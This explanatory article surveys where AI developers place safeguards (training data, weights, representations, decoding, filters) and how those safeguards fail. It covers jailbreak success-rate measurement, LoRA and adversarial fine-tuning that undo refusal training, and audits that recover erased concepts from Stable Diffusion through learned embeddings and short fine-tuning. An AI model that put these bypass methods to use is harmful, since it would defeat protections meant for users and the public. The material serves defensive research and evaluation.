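# Where in a model pipeline to place a safety intervention

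## The five places for a safeguard and the three ways it can fail

A safeguard is any intervention meant to stop an AI model, or the system around it, from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. Developers can put one in five places. They can change the data a model learns from, change its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), act on the representations it computes while it runs, change how it picks its output, or add filters that check its inputs and outputs. The placement strongly affects who can remove the safeguard later. A filter on a company's server does nothing once the model is running on someone else's computer, but a gap in the training data still affects the model there.

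### A request to a language model

When someone asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, what it can answer depends first on pretraining. In this opening stage, a developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. If that text included the relevant virology papers, the model has probably picked up some of their content. The earliest safeguard is to leave those papers out of the training data. OpenAI, for instance, uses safety classifiers when it prepares training data for GPT-5.6, one of its 2026 models.

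After pretraining alone, a model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions or decline them. Post-training changes the model's weights to teach it to do both. The developer trains the model on sample conversations, some of which contain refusals, and then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Unlearning also changes a trained model's weights, but to remove chosen knowledge (the forget domain) while keeping the rest (the retain domain).

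When a request arrives, the model turns it into vectors and passes them through dozens of layers. The vector of activations inside a layer is the model's representation of the input at that point. A developer can train a probe, a small classifier that reads representations, to detect when an answer is becoming dangerous. The developer can also steer the model by adding a vector to the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, lists steering and monitoring among that research's safety uses.

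The final layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and decoding is the rule that picks one. Most systems pick partly at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how often they pick unlikely tokens. A safeguard here lowers the probability of some continuations or discards them. Outside the model, a separate classifier can screen the question before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user.

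### A request to an image generator

An image generator has different parts but roughly the same places for a safeguard. For example, a user might request a nude picture of a real, named person. The generator learned from captioned images, so the developer can start by removing some of these images from the training data. Black Forest Labs (2026), the company behind the FLUX generators, filters several categories of nude and pornographic material out of its pretraining data, along with known child abuse material.

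A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. Guided by those vectors, a denoiser turns random noise step by step into a compressed image, which a decoder expands into pixels. Each of these parts can be a large model. *Black Forest Labs releases Flux 2 image models with open weights* (Holguin, 2025) describes FLUX.2 as combining a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model with a "rectified flow transformer", which acts as the denoiser, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses and restores the image.

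Developers can retrain the encoder or the denoiser to remove a visual concept such as nudity, a method called concept erasure. They can also steer each denoising step away from the concept without changing the weights, which is the closest equivalent in image generation to a safeguard at decoding. Filters can be added around the generator as well. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator, and a monitor model checks all text and images going into the generator and then the finished picture.

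### Where the categories blur

Circuit breaking, a method that edits a language model's weights to disrupt its representations of harmful content, could be classed under either weights or representations. It helps to consider separately what a safeguard alters and when it acts. Circuit breaking alters weights, and the developer finishes the work before anyone uses the model. Steering alters representations and has to be applied again on every request. A probe that blocks an answer reads representations but alters nothing inside the model, and it behaves like a filter because it has to be kept running.

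Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that developers should treat capability control as a goal separate from alignment, propose a coarser division. By capability control they mean hard limits on what a system will do in any context, including when someone is trying to get around them. They sort the methods into three layers:

- Data-based control covers filtering, careful selection and synthetic training data.
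- Learning-based control covers changes to weights and representations.
- System-based control covers system prompts, filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that read a model's reasoning, and rules on what information may reach an agent's tools.

The learning-based layer includes steering, even though steering happens at run time, because finding the right vector takes data and computation beforehand. Decoding has no layer of its own. This classification loses detail that matters for deciding who can undo a safeguard, because a steering vector, unlike a change to the weights, disappears when an operator stops adding it.

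Their other distinction, between suppressing a capability and removing it, matters more. Refusal training mostly suppresses a capability, because the model keeps the knowledge but learns not to use it. Steering and filters can only suppress. Data filtering and unlearning are meant to remove the capability, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite evidence that unlearned material leaves traces that can re-emerge. Data filtering also requires finding nearly every document that teaches the capability, and a capable model may still piece the answer together from harmless facts. Learning-based methods can work with an incomplete set of examples. The paper therefore recommends using all three layers together.

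### Three failures and three levels of access

A bypass is a way to get blocked output by changing only the input, not the model or its filters. For language models, this is usually called a jailbreak.

Cross-modal leakage occurs when a safeguard works in one modality, such as text, but fails when the same content arrives or leaves in another. For example, a filter that checks only typed prompts will miss the same words in a photograph.

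The last way a safeguard can fail is through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Adversarial fine-tuning uses data from the blocked domain to restore the capability. Benign fine-tuning uses unrelated data, such as a firm's customer-service logs, and may weaken the safeguard unintentionally. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much fine-tuning or other modification of the weights it takes to undo it.

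That amount can be small in practice because of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning updates every entry of each weight matrix *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Training the correction takes far less memory than training the whole model, and people can share the resulting small file separately. Defenders use the same technique to install safeguards.

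How much of this an attacker can attempt depends on access.

| Access | What the attacker controls | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The text, images or files sent to the model | All five placements |
| A fine-tuning service | Prompts, plus the examples used for further training | Filters, decoding, run-time steering, and which training jobs to accept |
| Full weights | The weights and everything that runs around them | Nothing after release |

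We can conclude from the table alone that whoever runs the weights can omit an external filter, a system prompt, a probe or a decoding rule. This takes no skill, so it hardly counts as an attack. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, therefore has only the safeguards that training left in it, and fine-tuning can erode those. For such models, Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust defence.

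A developer that keeps the weights private has more options for safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of a single model. Fable, the configuration for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If Anthropic published the weights, it could no longer decide who got which configuration.

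### Why success rates from different tests don't compare

Researchers usually report how well a safeguard holds as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the blocked output. The word "attempts" hides a choice. Many papers count requests, and score a request as a success if any one of *K* answers to it passes. If each answer has an independent probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one success is

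1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

If *p*, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1%, then 90 tries of the same attack on the same model have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a well-known result. An earlier paper had reported 89% success for its own method against 31% for a rival on the same Llama 2 model, but its method drew 392 answers per request and kept the best, while the rival drew only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also took another study's harmful requests and resampled answers to them 50 times without a jailbreak, reaching 83% success on a smaller Llama 2. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had scored 88%, under a slightly different judge.

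The judge, which can be a person, a list of phrases or another model, decides whether an answer counts as harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, using the same 50 requests. The measured success rate of attacks in little-used languages was 96.0% when the judge only looked for stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Much of the gap seems to come from answers that neither refused nor helped. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers selected for scoring only translated the request back into English.

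The number of tries mattered in that study too. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each plain request once, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 100% according to the phrase list and 50% according to the model judge. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because nobody had validated this version of the model judge against human labels, and picking the worst of 100 answers also selects for the judge's mistakes. But a single refusal is clearly weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

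Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. The rate a researcher should expect to observe is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each actually fail half the time, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the two, one system can appear to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

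Better judges help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets and found that JADES agreed best overall and that StrongReject and HarmBench also did consistently well. But a better judge can't fix a poor set of requests. One "harmful" test set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

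A safeguard can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so that rate needs to be read alongside the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. Two safeguards are comparable when one study tests both on the same requests, with the same judge and the same number of tries. Even a large gap between results from different papers may come from differences in measurement.

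### Several placements in one system

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a hosted model with safeguards at most of these points. OpenAI filtered the training data, though the card's brief description names only personal information. It trained the model to refuse, including against simulated jailbreaks. For higher-risk uses, classifiers read the model's activations as it writes. If they detect a worrying pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether to block the answer. Every conversation also goes through a fast classifier that looks for biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics and passes anything it flags to a slower model, which can block the response. Accounts that repeatedly trigger the monitors may be reviewed.

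OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from the classifiers and offline measures so that the layers are less likely to fail on the same input. This is the main technical argument for stacking safeguards, and it holds only if the failures are somewhat independent. The card's jailbreak benchmarks test the model without its production filters, and OpenAI says that they measure one layer.

The card's own numbers are also easy to misread. On OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, Astra by itself scored 0.998 for safety. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested a configuration with safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of benign ones. The two tests used different requests and different definitions of success, so the lower figure does not mean that adding safeguards made Astra worse.

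Reflection AI had fewer options with Beam because it is an open-weight language model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safeguards that downloaders receive with the weights, built in through filtered pretraining data, fine-tuning on examples of reasoning about safety, and reinforcement learning that penalised both harmful answers and needless refusals. On the company's own conversational test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Reinforcement learning improved the model's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but reduced how often it answered harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage, which merged the safety-trained model with a more capable one, partly reversed both changes.

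The data filtering was also fairly general. It targeted sexual content and personal information, and Reflection AI leaves filters for specific harms to future models. Beam scored 52% on the text-only part of a virology test on which human experts scored 21.1%. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so the score doesn't show that Beam can help build a weapon, but it does show that the weights still contain a good deal of dual-use laboratory knowledge. The main barrier to misusing that knowledge is the model's refusal training, which anyone with a copy of the weights can try to undo by fine-tuning.

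## An image generator trained without unsafe pictures

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator. Users found it harder to make pornographic images with it than with earlier versions, which Fortune (2022) attributed to a cleaner training set. The developers had used a detector to estimate how likely each of their web images was to be unsafe. Microsoft's catalogue page for the later version 2.1 gives the cutoff as 0.1 and labels it conservative.

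Some users protested. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, replied that people could fine-tune the model on pornographic images. According to The Decoder, he also said that no critic had given a good reason to publish a model containing both that material and images of children. Stability AI released version 2.1 within weeks, and its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) lists "less restrictive dataset filtering" among the changes.

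It's hard to tell from this episode how much filtering achieves, because version 2 also had a new text encoder. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, avoided the problem by training the same generator repeatedly and changing only the training pictures. Their generator has a 1.2-billion-parameter denoiser and a text encoder that stays fixed during training. The full corpus holds 7.94 million captioned images from other image generators. LlavaGuard, an open model that checks images against nine categories of harm, flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues either removed these or repeated them until they made up 5% or 9.6% of the corpus.

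They then gave each finished model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, with 1,000 aimed at each category of harm. Many of the prompts came from sites where people share generated images, so "adversarial" here mostly means asking for something unsafe, without any special trick. LlavaGuard classified the generated images.

### More unsafe pictures in, more out

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe output | Unsafe output after fine-tuning on safe images |
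|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 33.1% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 30.2% |

Among the four large corpora, unsafe output rises with the unsafe share and then levels off. Friedrich and colleagues summarise the pattern with a saturating curve, where *p* is the unsafe share in percent:

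unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*<sup>1.16</sup> / (1.2<sup>1.16</sup> + *p*<sup>1.16</sup>)

On this curve, half of the possible increase occurs by 1.2%, the corpus's natural level. The good fit (*R*² = 0.94) was almost guaranteed, because the curve has four adjustable parameters and the experiment has only four distinct doses.

The difference between clean and unfiltered data persists when the models are retrained. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on each corpus with different random seeds and tested each model five times. The rates ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% for the clean models and from 20.6% to 22.9% for those trained on unfiltered data. The ranges don't overlap, but the clean models vary enough that a difference of two or three percentage points between single runs could be due to chance.

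On harmless prompts, every model produced between 0.5% and 1.5% unsafe images, with no trend across models. Friedrich and colleagues describe the step from 1.2% unsafe training data to 20.6% unsafe output as a 17-fold amplification, but the ratio is that high mostly because nine in ten test prompts ask for unsafe pictures. The results for adversarial prompts alone are more useful. On those prompts, cleaning the natural corpus cut unsafe output by about a fifth, from 22.8% to 18.3%. The paper's larger estimate, a cut of about 35%, starts from a corpus in which unsafe images were repeated until they made up 5% of the data.

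Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, which isn't surprising when it removed only 1.2% of the pictures. But filtering can make a model worse. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, chose 11 kinds of content to exclude, including weapons and copyrighted characters, which together appeared in about 38% of their dataset. Leaving those images out reduced how often the model drew the excluded content on request from 56.42% to 5.87%, but it also lowered the model's score for following permitted prompts from 84.21 to 79.30. They recovered some of the loss by training on all the images while steering the unwanted concepts into a branch of the network that the developer detaches before use. That model scored 82.31 and drew the excluded content 13.29% of the time.

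Filtering seems much more effective in that study than in Friedrich's, probably in part because a judge in that study only had to decide whether the picture contained a particular thing, such as a gun. LlavaGuard's categories include cruelty and humiliation, which a model can depict in many ways.

### Proportion or number

Two of the models in the table trained on the same 96,000 unsafe pictures. The share of output that was unsafe was 20.6% when these pictures were among 7.94 million images and 26.2% when they were among one million. So the number of unsafe pictures in the training data doesn't by itself determine how much of the output is unsafe.

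Reducing the number of unsafe pictures while keeping their proportion fixed did not lower the rate. A random million images with the natural 1.2% share contained only 12,000 unsafe pictures, an eighth as many as the full corpus, yet the resulting rate of 21.5% was statistically indistinguishable from the full corpus's 20.6%. With 100,000 images, 1,200 of them unsafe, the rate was higher. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that such a small corpus lacks variety and produces a worse model in general.

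However, all these models trained for the same number of steps, so a higher proportion of unsafe pictures also meant more exposure to them. Each model processed 100,000 batches of 256 images, or 25.6 million images counting repeats. About 310,000 of those were unsafe at a 1.2% share, and about 2.5 million at 9.6%, whatever the size of the corpus.

To separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from that of total exposure, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model on a 0.6% share for twice as long, so that it processed about as many unsafe images as the 1.2% model. Its rate stayed close to 18.4% throughout the second half of training, whereas the 1.2% model reached 20.0% on the same prompts. This was one run and the gap is small, but I would expect the rate to have kept climbing if it depended on total exposure.

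 A developer who halves the unsafe share should therefore gain about as much with one million images as with eight million.

### What remains at zero

The model trained without flagged pictures still produced unsafe images for 16.6% of the prompts. These failures are partly due to chance. When Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts 16 times each through this model, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 2% always did, and the rest did occasionally. Someone with 16 tries could therefore get an unsafe image from about 43% of the prompts.

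One possible explanation is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe training pictures. Friedrich and colleagues labeled the corpus with three more classifiers and kept only the images that all four labeled safe. This removed another 14.7% of the supposedly clean pool, mostly because of one strict classifier, but unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. That drop may be partly due to chance, given how much the clean models varied between seeds.

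The problem may also come from using synthetic training images. To check, the researchers trained a model on 1.49 million real web images that LlavaGuard had passed. The rate rose to 23.1%, higher than for the synthetic corpus with its unsafe pictures left in. The experiment doesn't show why, but it suggests that the choice of safe pictures can matter as much as removing unsafe ones.

The text encoder was another possible cause, because it had already been trained on web data. Friedrich and colleagues retrained the generator with two other encoders: CLIP, a widely used model that maps text and images into a shared space, and SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP with safety training.

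| Text encoder | Unsafe output, clean corpus | Unsafe output, 1.2% corpus |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the default) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Filtering the pictures helped by three to four points with every encoder, so the effects of filtering and safety training are additive. CLIP and SafeCLIP share an architecture, so the gap between them, about five points on the clean corpus, is the fairest estimate of the safety training's effect. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) warn in *SafeR-CLIP* that this sort of fine-tuning often damages CLIP's general performance, but Friedrich's image-quality scores were nearly the same for both encoders.

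*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) used a form of unlearning to make the encoder. The team fine-tuned CLIP on 165,000 matched sets of safe and unsafe captions and images, so that an unsafe caption would produce nearly the same vector as its safe counterpart. They also tested a CLIP model trained on data filtered to remove sexual and other unsuitable content. When choosing the best match for unsafe text from a collection that included nude images, the original CLIP picked a nude image 57.1% of the time, the model trained on filtered data 55.6%, and Safe-CLIP 8.4%.

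SafeCLIP's success doesn't prove that the ordinary encoder causes the unsafe output. If SafeCLIP turns a request for a bloody fight into something closer to a request for an ordinary crowd, the denoiser receives fewer requests for violent images but may still be able to draw them.

Friedrich and colleagues tried a more direct test on the default encoder. They averaged its vectors for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, and took the difference as an "unsafe direction". With *u* as a vector of length one in that direction, they replaced each prompt vector *c* with

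*c′* = *c* − (*c* · *u*)*u*

which removes whatever part of *c* points along *u*. The rate was 15.6% before the change and 16.8% after it, with a margin of about 1.1 points on each. Removing a random direction gave 15.4%. No single direction of this kind seems to be responsible, though the encoder could still carry the same information in a more complicated form.

### Unsafe scenes from safe parts

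Friedrich and colleagues could not trace the remaining unsafe output to missed pictures, synthetic data or one feature of the encoder, so they suggest composition as the cause. A model that has learned knives, people and red paint from harmless pictures may be able to combine them into a stabbing. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) gives a harmless example of this, an avocado-shaped chair, which a model can draw without having seen one.

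Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They trained small generators from scratch on simple shapes and knew exactly what each model had seen. After training on three quarters of the possible pairs of colour and shape, the models drew all the remaining pairs correctly. They were much worse at going beyond the range of their training data, with 51.5% accuracy for circles larger or smaller than any in training. Some combinations also failed. Models asked to draw a given number of a given shape got the shape right only 10.0% of the time on unseen pairs, even after training on three quarters of the pairs.

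This makes composition a plausible explanation for violent scenes, whose parts are common in ordinary pictures. It less clearly explains nudity, if the training set really contained none. Yet nudity prompts were the largest source of unsafe images from the clean model, with 154 out of 609 in one sample. The model may be extrapolating from lightly clothed people, or the filter and the judge may classify borderline pictures inconsistently.

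*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that harmless concepts can combine into a harmful image. It tested 13 generators on 51 pairs of concepts that are harmless separately, such as a syringe and white powder. FLUX.1 nearly always drew what the prompt described, and avoided the unsafe result only 1.57% of the time. But these generators were not trained on data cleaned to Friedrich's standard, so their training data may have included such scenes.

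A direct test of the composition hypothesis would remove one of the harmless ingredients from the training data and check whether the unsafe scene disappears. Friedrich and colleagues didn't run this test. They argue for the hypothesis by ruling out alternatives, and they haven't fully ruled out mistakes by the judge.

When the clean models were a quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard classified about 29% to 34% of their images as unsafe, roughly twice the final rate. It seems unlikely that the partly trained models were better at drawing unsafe scenes. In a separate fine-tuning run, Friedrich and colleagues saw the judge flag damaged images as unsafe. The low rate on harmless prompts is reassuring, but a judge may make more mistakes on distorted pictures of fights than of dogs.

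The clean model's unsafe-image rate ranges from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four judges. One of them, Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, matched human labels on only 59.0% of 400 generated images in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), where the best of three checkers reached 89.2%. In the human check for *LlavaGuard* (2024), only three colleagues, none with safety expertise, reviewed 105 images each, and they could see the classifier's verdict. Cleaner data gives safer output by all four judges' measurements, but how much of the remaining 16.6% a person would call unsafe is much less certain.

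### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Developers usually train a generator further after pretraining, often on attractive images to improve its style. Friedrich and colleagues did this to all seven models, using about 3,100 images that all four judges had passed. Unsafe output rose in every case, as the last column of the first table shows.

The clean model's rate rose by 8.7 points to 25.3%, about where the model with 5% unsafe data had started. The rates of the other three large-corpus models rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. Only the rate of the model trained on 100,000 images rose more than the clean model's, by 9.6 points. The order of the large-corpus models stayed the same, but the benefit of removing the natural 1.2% of unsafe pictures shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3.

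The new pictures contained nothing unsafe, so the models can't have learned unsafe content from them. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their images more realistic, so that requests which used to produce muddled images now produced recognisable unsafe scenes. Overtraining may also have damaged the models, since the original schedule went through the small dataset about 1,600 times. However, a run one twentieth as long raised the clean model's rate by the same 8.7 points. The clean SafeCLIP model's rate also rose in that shorter run, from 9.2% to 18.6%, but stayed below the default model's 24.5%.

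This was benign fine-tuning. The study didn't include adversarial fine-tuning on unsafe pictures, the route that Mostaque had recommended to his critics.

### Why nudity responds to filtering and hate barely does

Across the seven models, nudity and sexual content in the output closely tracked the unsafe share of the training data. Hate and self-harm content showed no significant relationship to that share. Between the model trained on the clean corpus and the one trained on the natural corpus, nudity rose from 2.7% to 4.5% of all images, while hate fell from 0.57% to 0.45% and self-harm from 0.23% to 0.18%.

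Friedrich and colleagues argue that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like and can't easily make up for their absence. Whether a picture is hateful tends to depend on who is in it and what the scene implies, and a model can learn all the parts from ordinary photographs. Weapons fit this explanation less well. They are visually specific and made up 37.5% of the unsafe training pictures, but increasing the unsafe share from zero to 9.6% raised weapons output by only 0.8 points. Removing the largest category is therefore not necessarily the best use of a filter.

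The self-harm result is weaker than it looks. Only 0.2% of the unsafe training pictures, or roughly 200 images, were in that category, so the filter had little to remove. The judge's labels also don't separate the categories reliably. In a sample of 4,000 prompts, the self-harm prompts produced 68 unsafe images from the clean model, but in the full test of 10,000 prompts, LlavaGuard labelled only about 23 images as self-harm, so it must have put most of the unsafe images from self-harm prompts in other categories. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports a similar difficulty among human raters, who found violence in 71.9% of images made from self-harm prompts and self-harm in only 34.5%.

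### Newer generators produce more unsafe images

Friedrich and colleagues also compared existing generators released over more than four years and found that newer ones tended to produce unsafe images more often. Images of nudity stayed roughly as common, while images of self-harm became more common. This could be because companies filter nudity out of their training data and pay less attention to other unsafe content, but few publish enough detail to confirm it.

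The increase may have causes other than carelessness by developers. A company that filters only illegal material may meet its own policy but still do badly under LlavaGuard's broader one. Newer models are also better at drawing what a prompt describes. Zhang and colleagues found that generators that followed prompts more closely failed their safety test more often, and that some weaker models looked safe only because they couldn't draw the requested combination. Size alone probably isn't the cause, since tripling the size of Friedrich's generator left its rates almost unchanged, at 16.3% with clean data and 19.7% with the natural corpus.

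## Erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion's weights

Filtering an existing generator's training data means training it again. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that this took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0. They ran 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and a detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and, even after filtering, 417 from version 2.0. They proposed concept erasure instead, which doesn't require retraining from scratch.

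### Training the denoiser away from a concept

Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name and no new pictures. It starts from a formula for how likely each image should be after the edit:

P<sub>new</sub>(*x*) ∝ P<sub>old</sub>(*x*) / P<sub>old</sub>(*c* | *x*)<sup>η</sup>

Here P<sub>old</sub>(*x*) is the original model's probability of producing image *x*, and P<sub>old</sub>(*c* | *x*) is the probability that *x* shows the concept *c*. The more clearly an image shows the concept, the less likely it becomes, and η sets the strength of this effect.

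A diffusion model doesn't compute these probabilities directly. At each step, its denoiser (in Stable Diffusion, a network of a type called a U-Net) predicts the noise in an unfinished picture *x<sub>t</sub>*, and this prediction indicates which changes would make the picture more probable. Bayes' rule then turns the formula into a target for the predicted noise:

ε<sub>new</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *c*) = ε<sub>old</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*) − η[ε<sub>old</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *c*) − ε<sub>old</sub>(*x<sub>t</sub>*)]

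The part in square brackets is the difference that naming the concept makes to the prediction. ESD subtracts it.

To erase the French horn, a harmless object that several later studies also erased, the developer makes two copies of the denoiser and freezes one. The other copy partly generates an image of a French horn. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that unfinished image twice, once with the prompt "French horn" and once with no prompt. If these predictions are 0.5 and 0.3 at one point in the image, then with η = 1 the target there is 0.3 − (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. The developer adjusts the second copy to bring its prediction closer to this target. After 1,000 such steps, the words "French horn" steer the image away from horns.

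The result depends on which layers the developer trains. The prompt enters the model through the cross-attention layers, so training only those mostly affects prompts that name the concept. This suits erasing an artist's style. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style by training the other layers, they also damaged the styles of other artists. To erase nudity, they trained the other layers because many prompts that produce nude images don't mention nudity.

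"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" claimed that users could not get around the edit even with access to the weights, so the weights were safe to publish. Later studies showed that users could get around it.

### Changing what a word means to the denoiser

A second paper from the same group replaced the training with a single calculation that takes less than a minute. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edited two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One turns a word's vector *c* into a key, which determines which parts of the picture respond to the word. The other turns it into a value, which is the information those parts receive. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces each old matrix *W*<sub>old</sub> with the matrix *W* that minimises

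Σ<sub>erase</sub> ‖*W c<sub>i</sub>* − *v<sub>i</sub>*\*‖² + Σ<sub>keep</sub> ‖*W c<sub>j</sub>* − *W*<sub>old</sub> *c<sub>j</sub>*‖²

The first sum pulls the output for each erased concept towards a replacement *v*\*, which is the old output for some other text. For an artist's name, the replacement could be "art", and for nudity it was an empty prompt. The second sum holds a list of other concepts in place. Both sums are quadratic in *W*, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

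*W* = (Σ *v<sub>i</sub>*\* *c<sub>i</sub>*<sup>T</sup> + Σ *W*<sub>old</sub> *c<sub>j</sub>* *c<sub>j</sub>*<sup>T</sup>)(Σ *c<sub>i</sub>* *c<sub>i</sub>*<sup>T</sup> + Σ *c<sub>j</sub>* *c<sub>j</sub>*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>

For example, a developer could replace "French horn" with "musical instrument" and put "trumpet" on the list of words to keep. A request for a French horn would then give the denoiser the information it used to get for a generic instrument. But multiplying by a matrix is a linear operation, so the outputs for words on neither list also change if their vectors overlap with the horn's. The edit might change "bugle" by accident and hardly affect a description of the horn that avoids its name. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that may still draw a jeep after "car" has been erased.

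UCE can erase many concepts at once. Erasing 100 artists lowered a score for how well images matched their prompts only from 31.3 to 30.1, but erasing 500 lowered it to 21.1, and image quality collapsed.

Researchers still compare new methods with ESD and UCE, as in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), but the two methods sometimes need changes to work on newer generators. According to *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), ESD as published is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different sampling schedule. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD's loss for generators that predict a velocity instead of noise. UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026).

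### What a 2023 audit recovered

Later in 2023, Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Five of the methods, including ESD and UCE, edit the weights, and the other two only guide the sampling. The attacker could read the weights but not change them, knew the erasure method, and had some example pictures from a web search. The attacker learned a vector from these pictures and gave it to the model in place of the concept's name. This bypasses the erasure, but the attacker can't type the vector as a prompt, so they have to run the model themselves or find a service that accepts custom vectors.

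All seven methods worked when the prompt named the concept. With the learned vectors, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object rose from 9.9% to 57.9%, averaged over ten objects and all seven methods. For the five methods that edit weights, the average rose from 3.5% to 50%. A celebrity detector's recognition rate for two erased film stars rose from 8.2% to 67.1%. For erased painting styles, 50 people rated the similarity to the artist's real work at 1.3 out of 5 before the attack and 3.7 after it.

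For nudity, the attack added a vector for the concept to every prompt, and a detector's average count of exposed body parts rose from 26.2 to 170.9. Because of that vector, a count above the unedited model's 99.8 doesn't mean that erasure made the model worse.

Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods act like input filters. They stop the usual words for a concept from producing images of it, but leave the model able to generate them. The vectors learned on erased models also worked in the original model, which suggests that erasure had mostly disconnected the concept from its name.

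It's also possible that the learned vectors taught the models something new. To check this, Pham and colleagues trained two small generators on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second generator's data. Recovery worked much worse for the missing digit. This supports their conclusion, although a digit generator is far simpler than Stable Diffusion. But their claim that the attack fully circumvents all seven methods is too strong. With one method, Forget-Me-Not, churches and English springer spaniels stayed at 0% and chain saws reached only 0.2%.

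### Fine-tuning erased objects back

The audit excluded fine-tuning because Pham and colleagues considered it a trivial way to undo erasure. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, measured how little fine-tuning is needed. They erased the same ten objects with ESD and UCE, then tried two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning. The first was 500 steps of DreamBooth, a common technique for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures. The second was about 200 steps of ESD in reverse, which adds the concept's contribution instead of subtracting it. In a timing test on one object, both took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

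The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object in the two studies.

| Test | French horn, ESD | Ten objects, ESD | French horn, UCE | Ten objects, UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, after erasure | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Audit, with a learned vector | 81.6% | 60.1% | 99.4% | 59.4% |
| Liu and Zhang, after erasure | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.2% |
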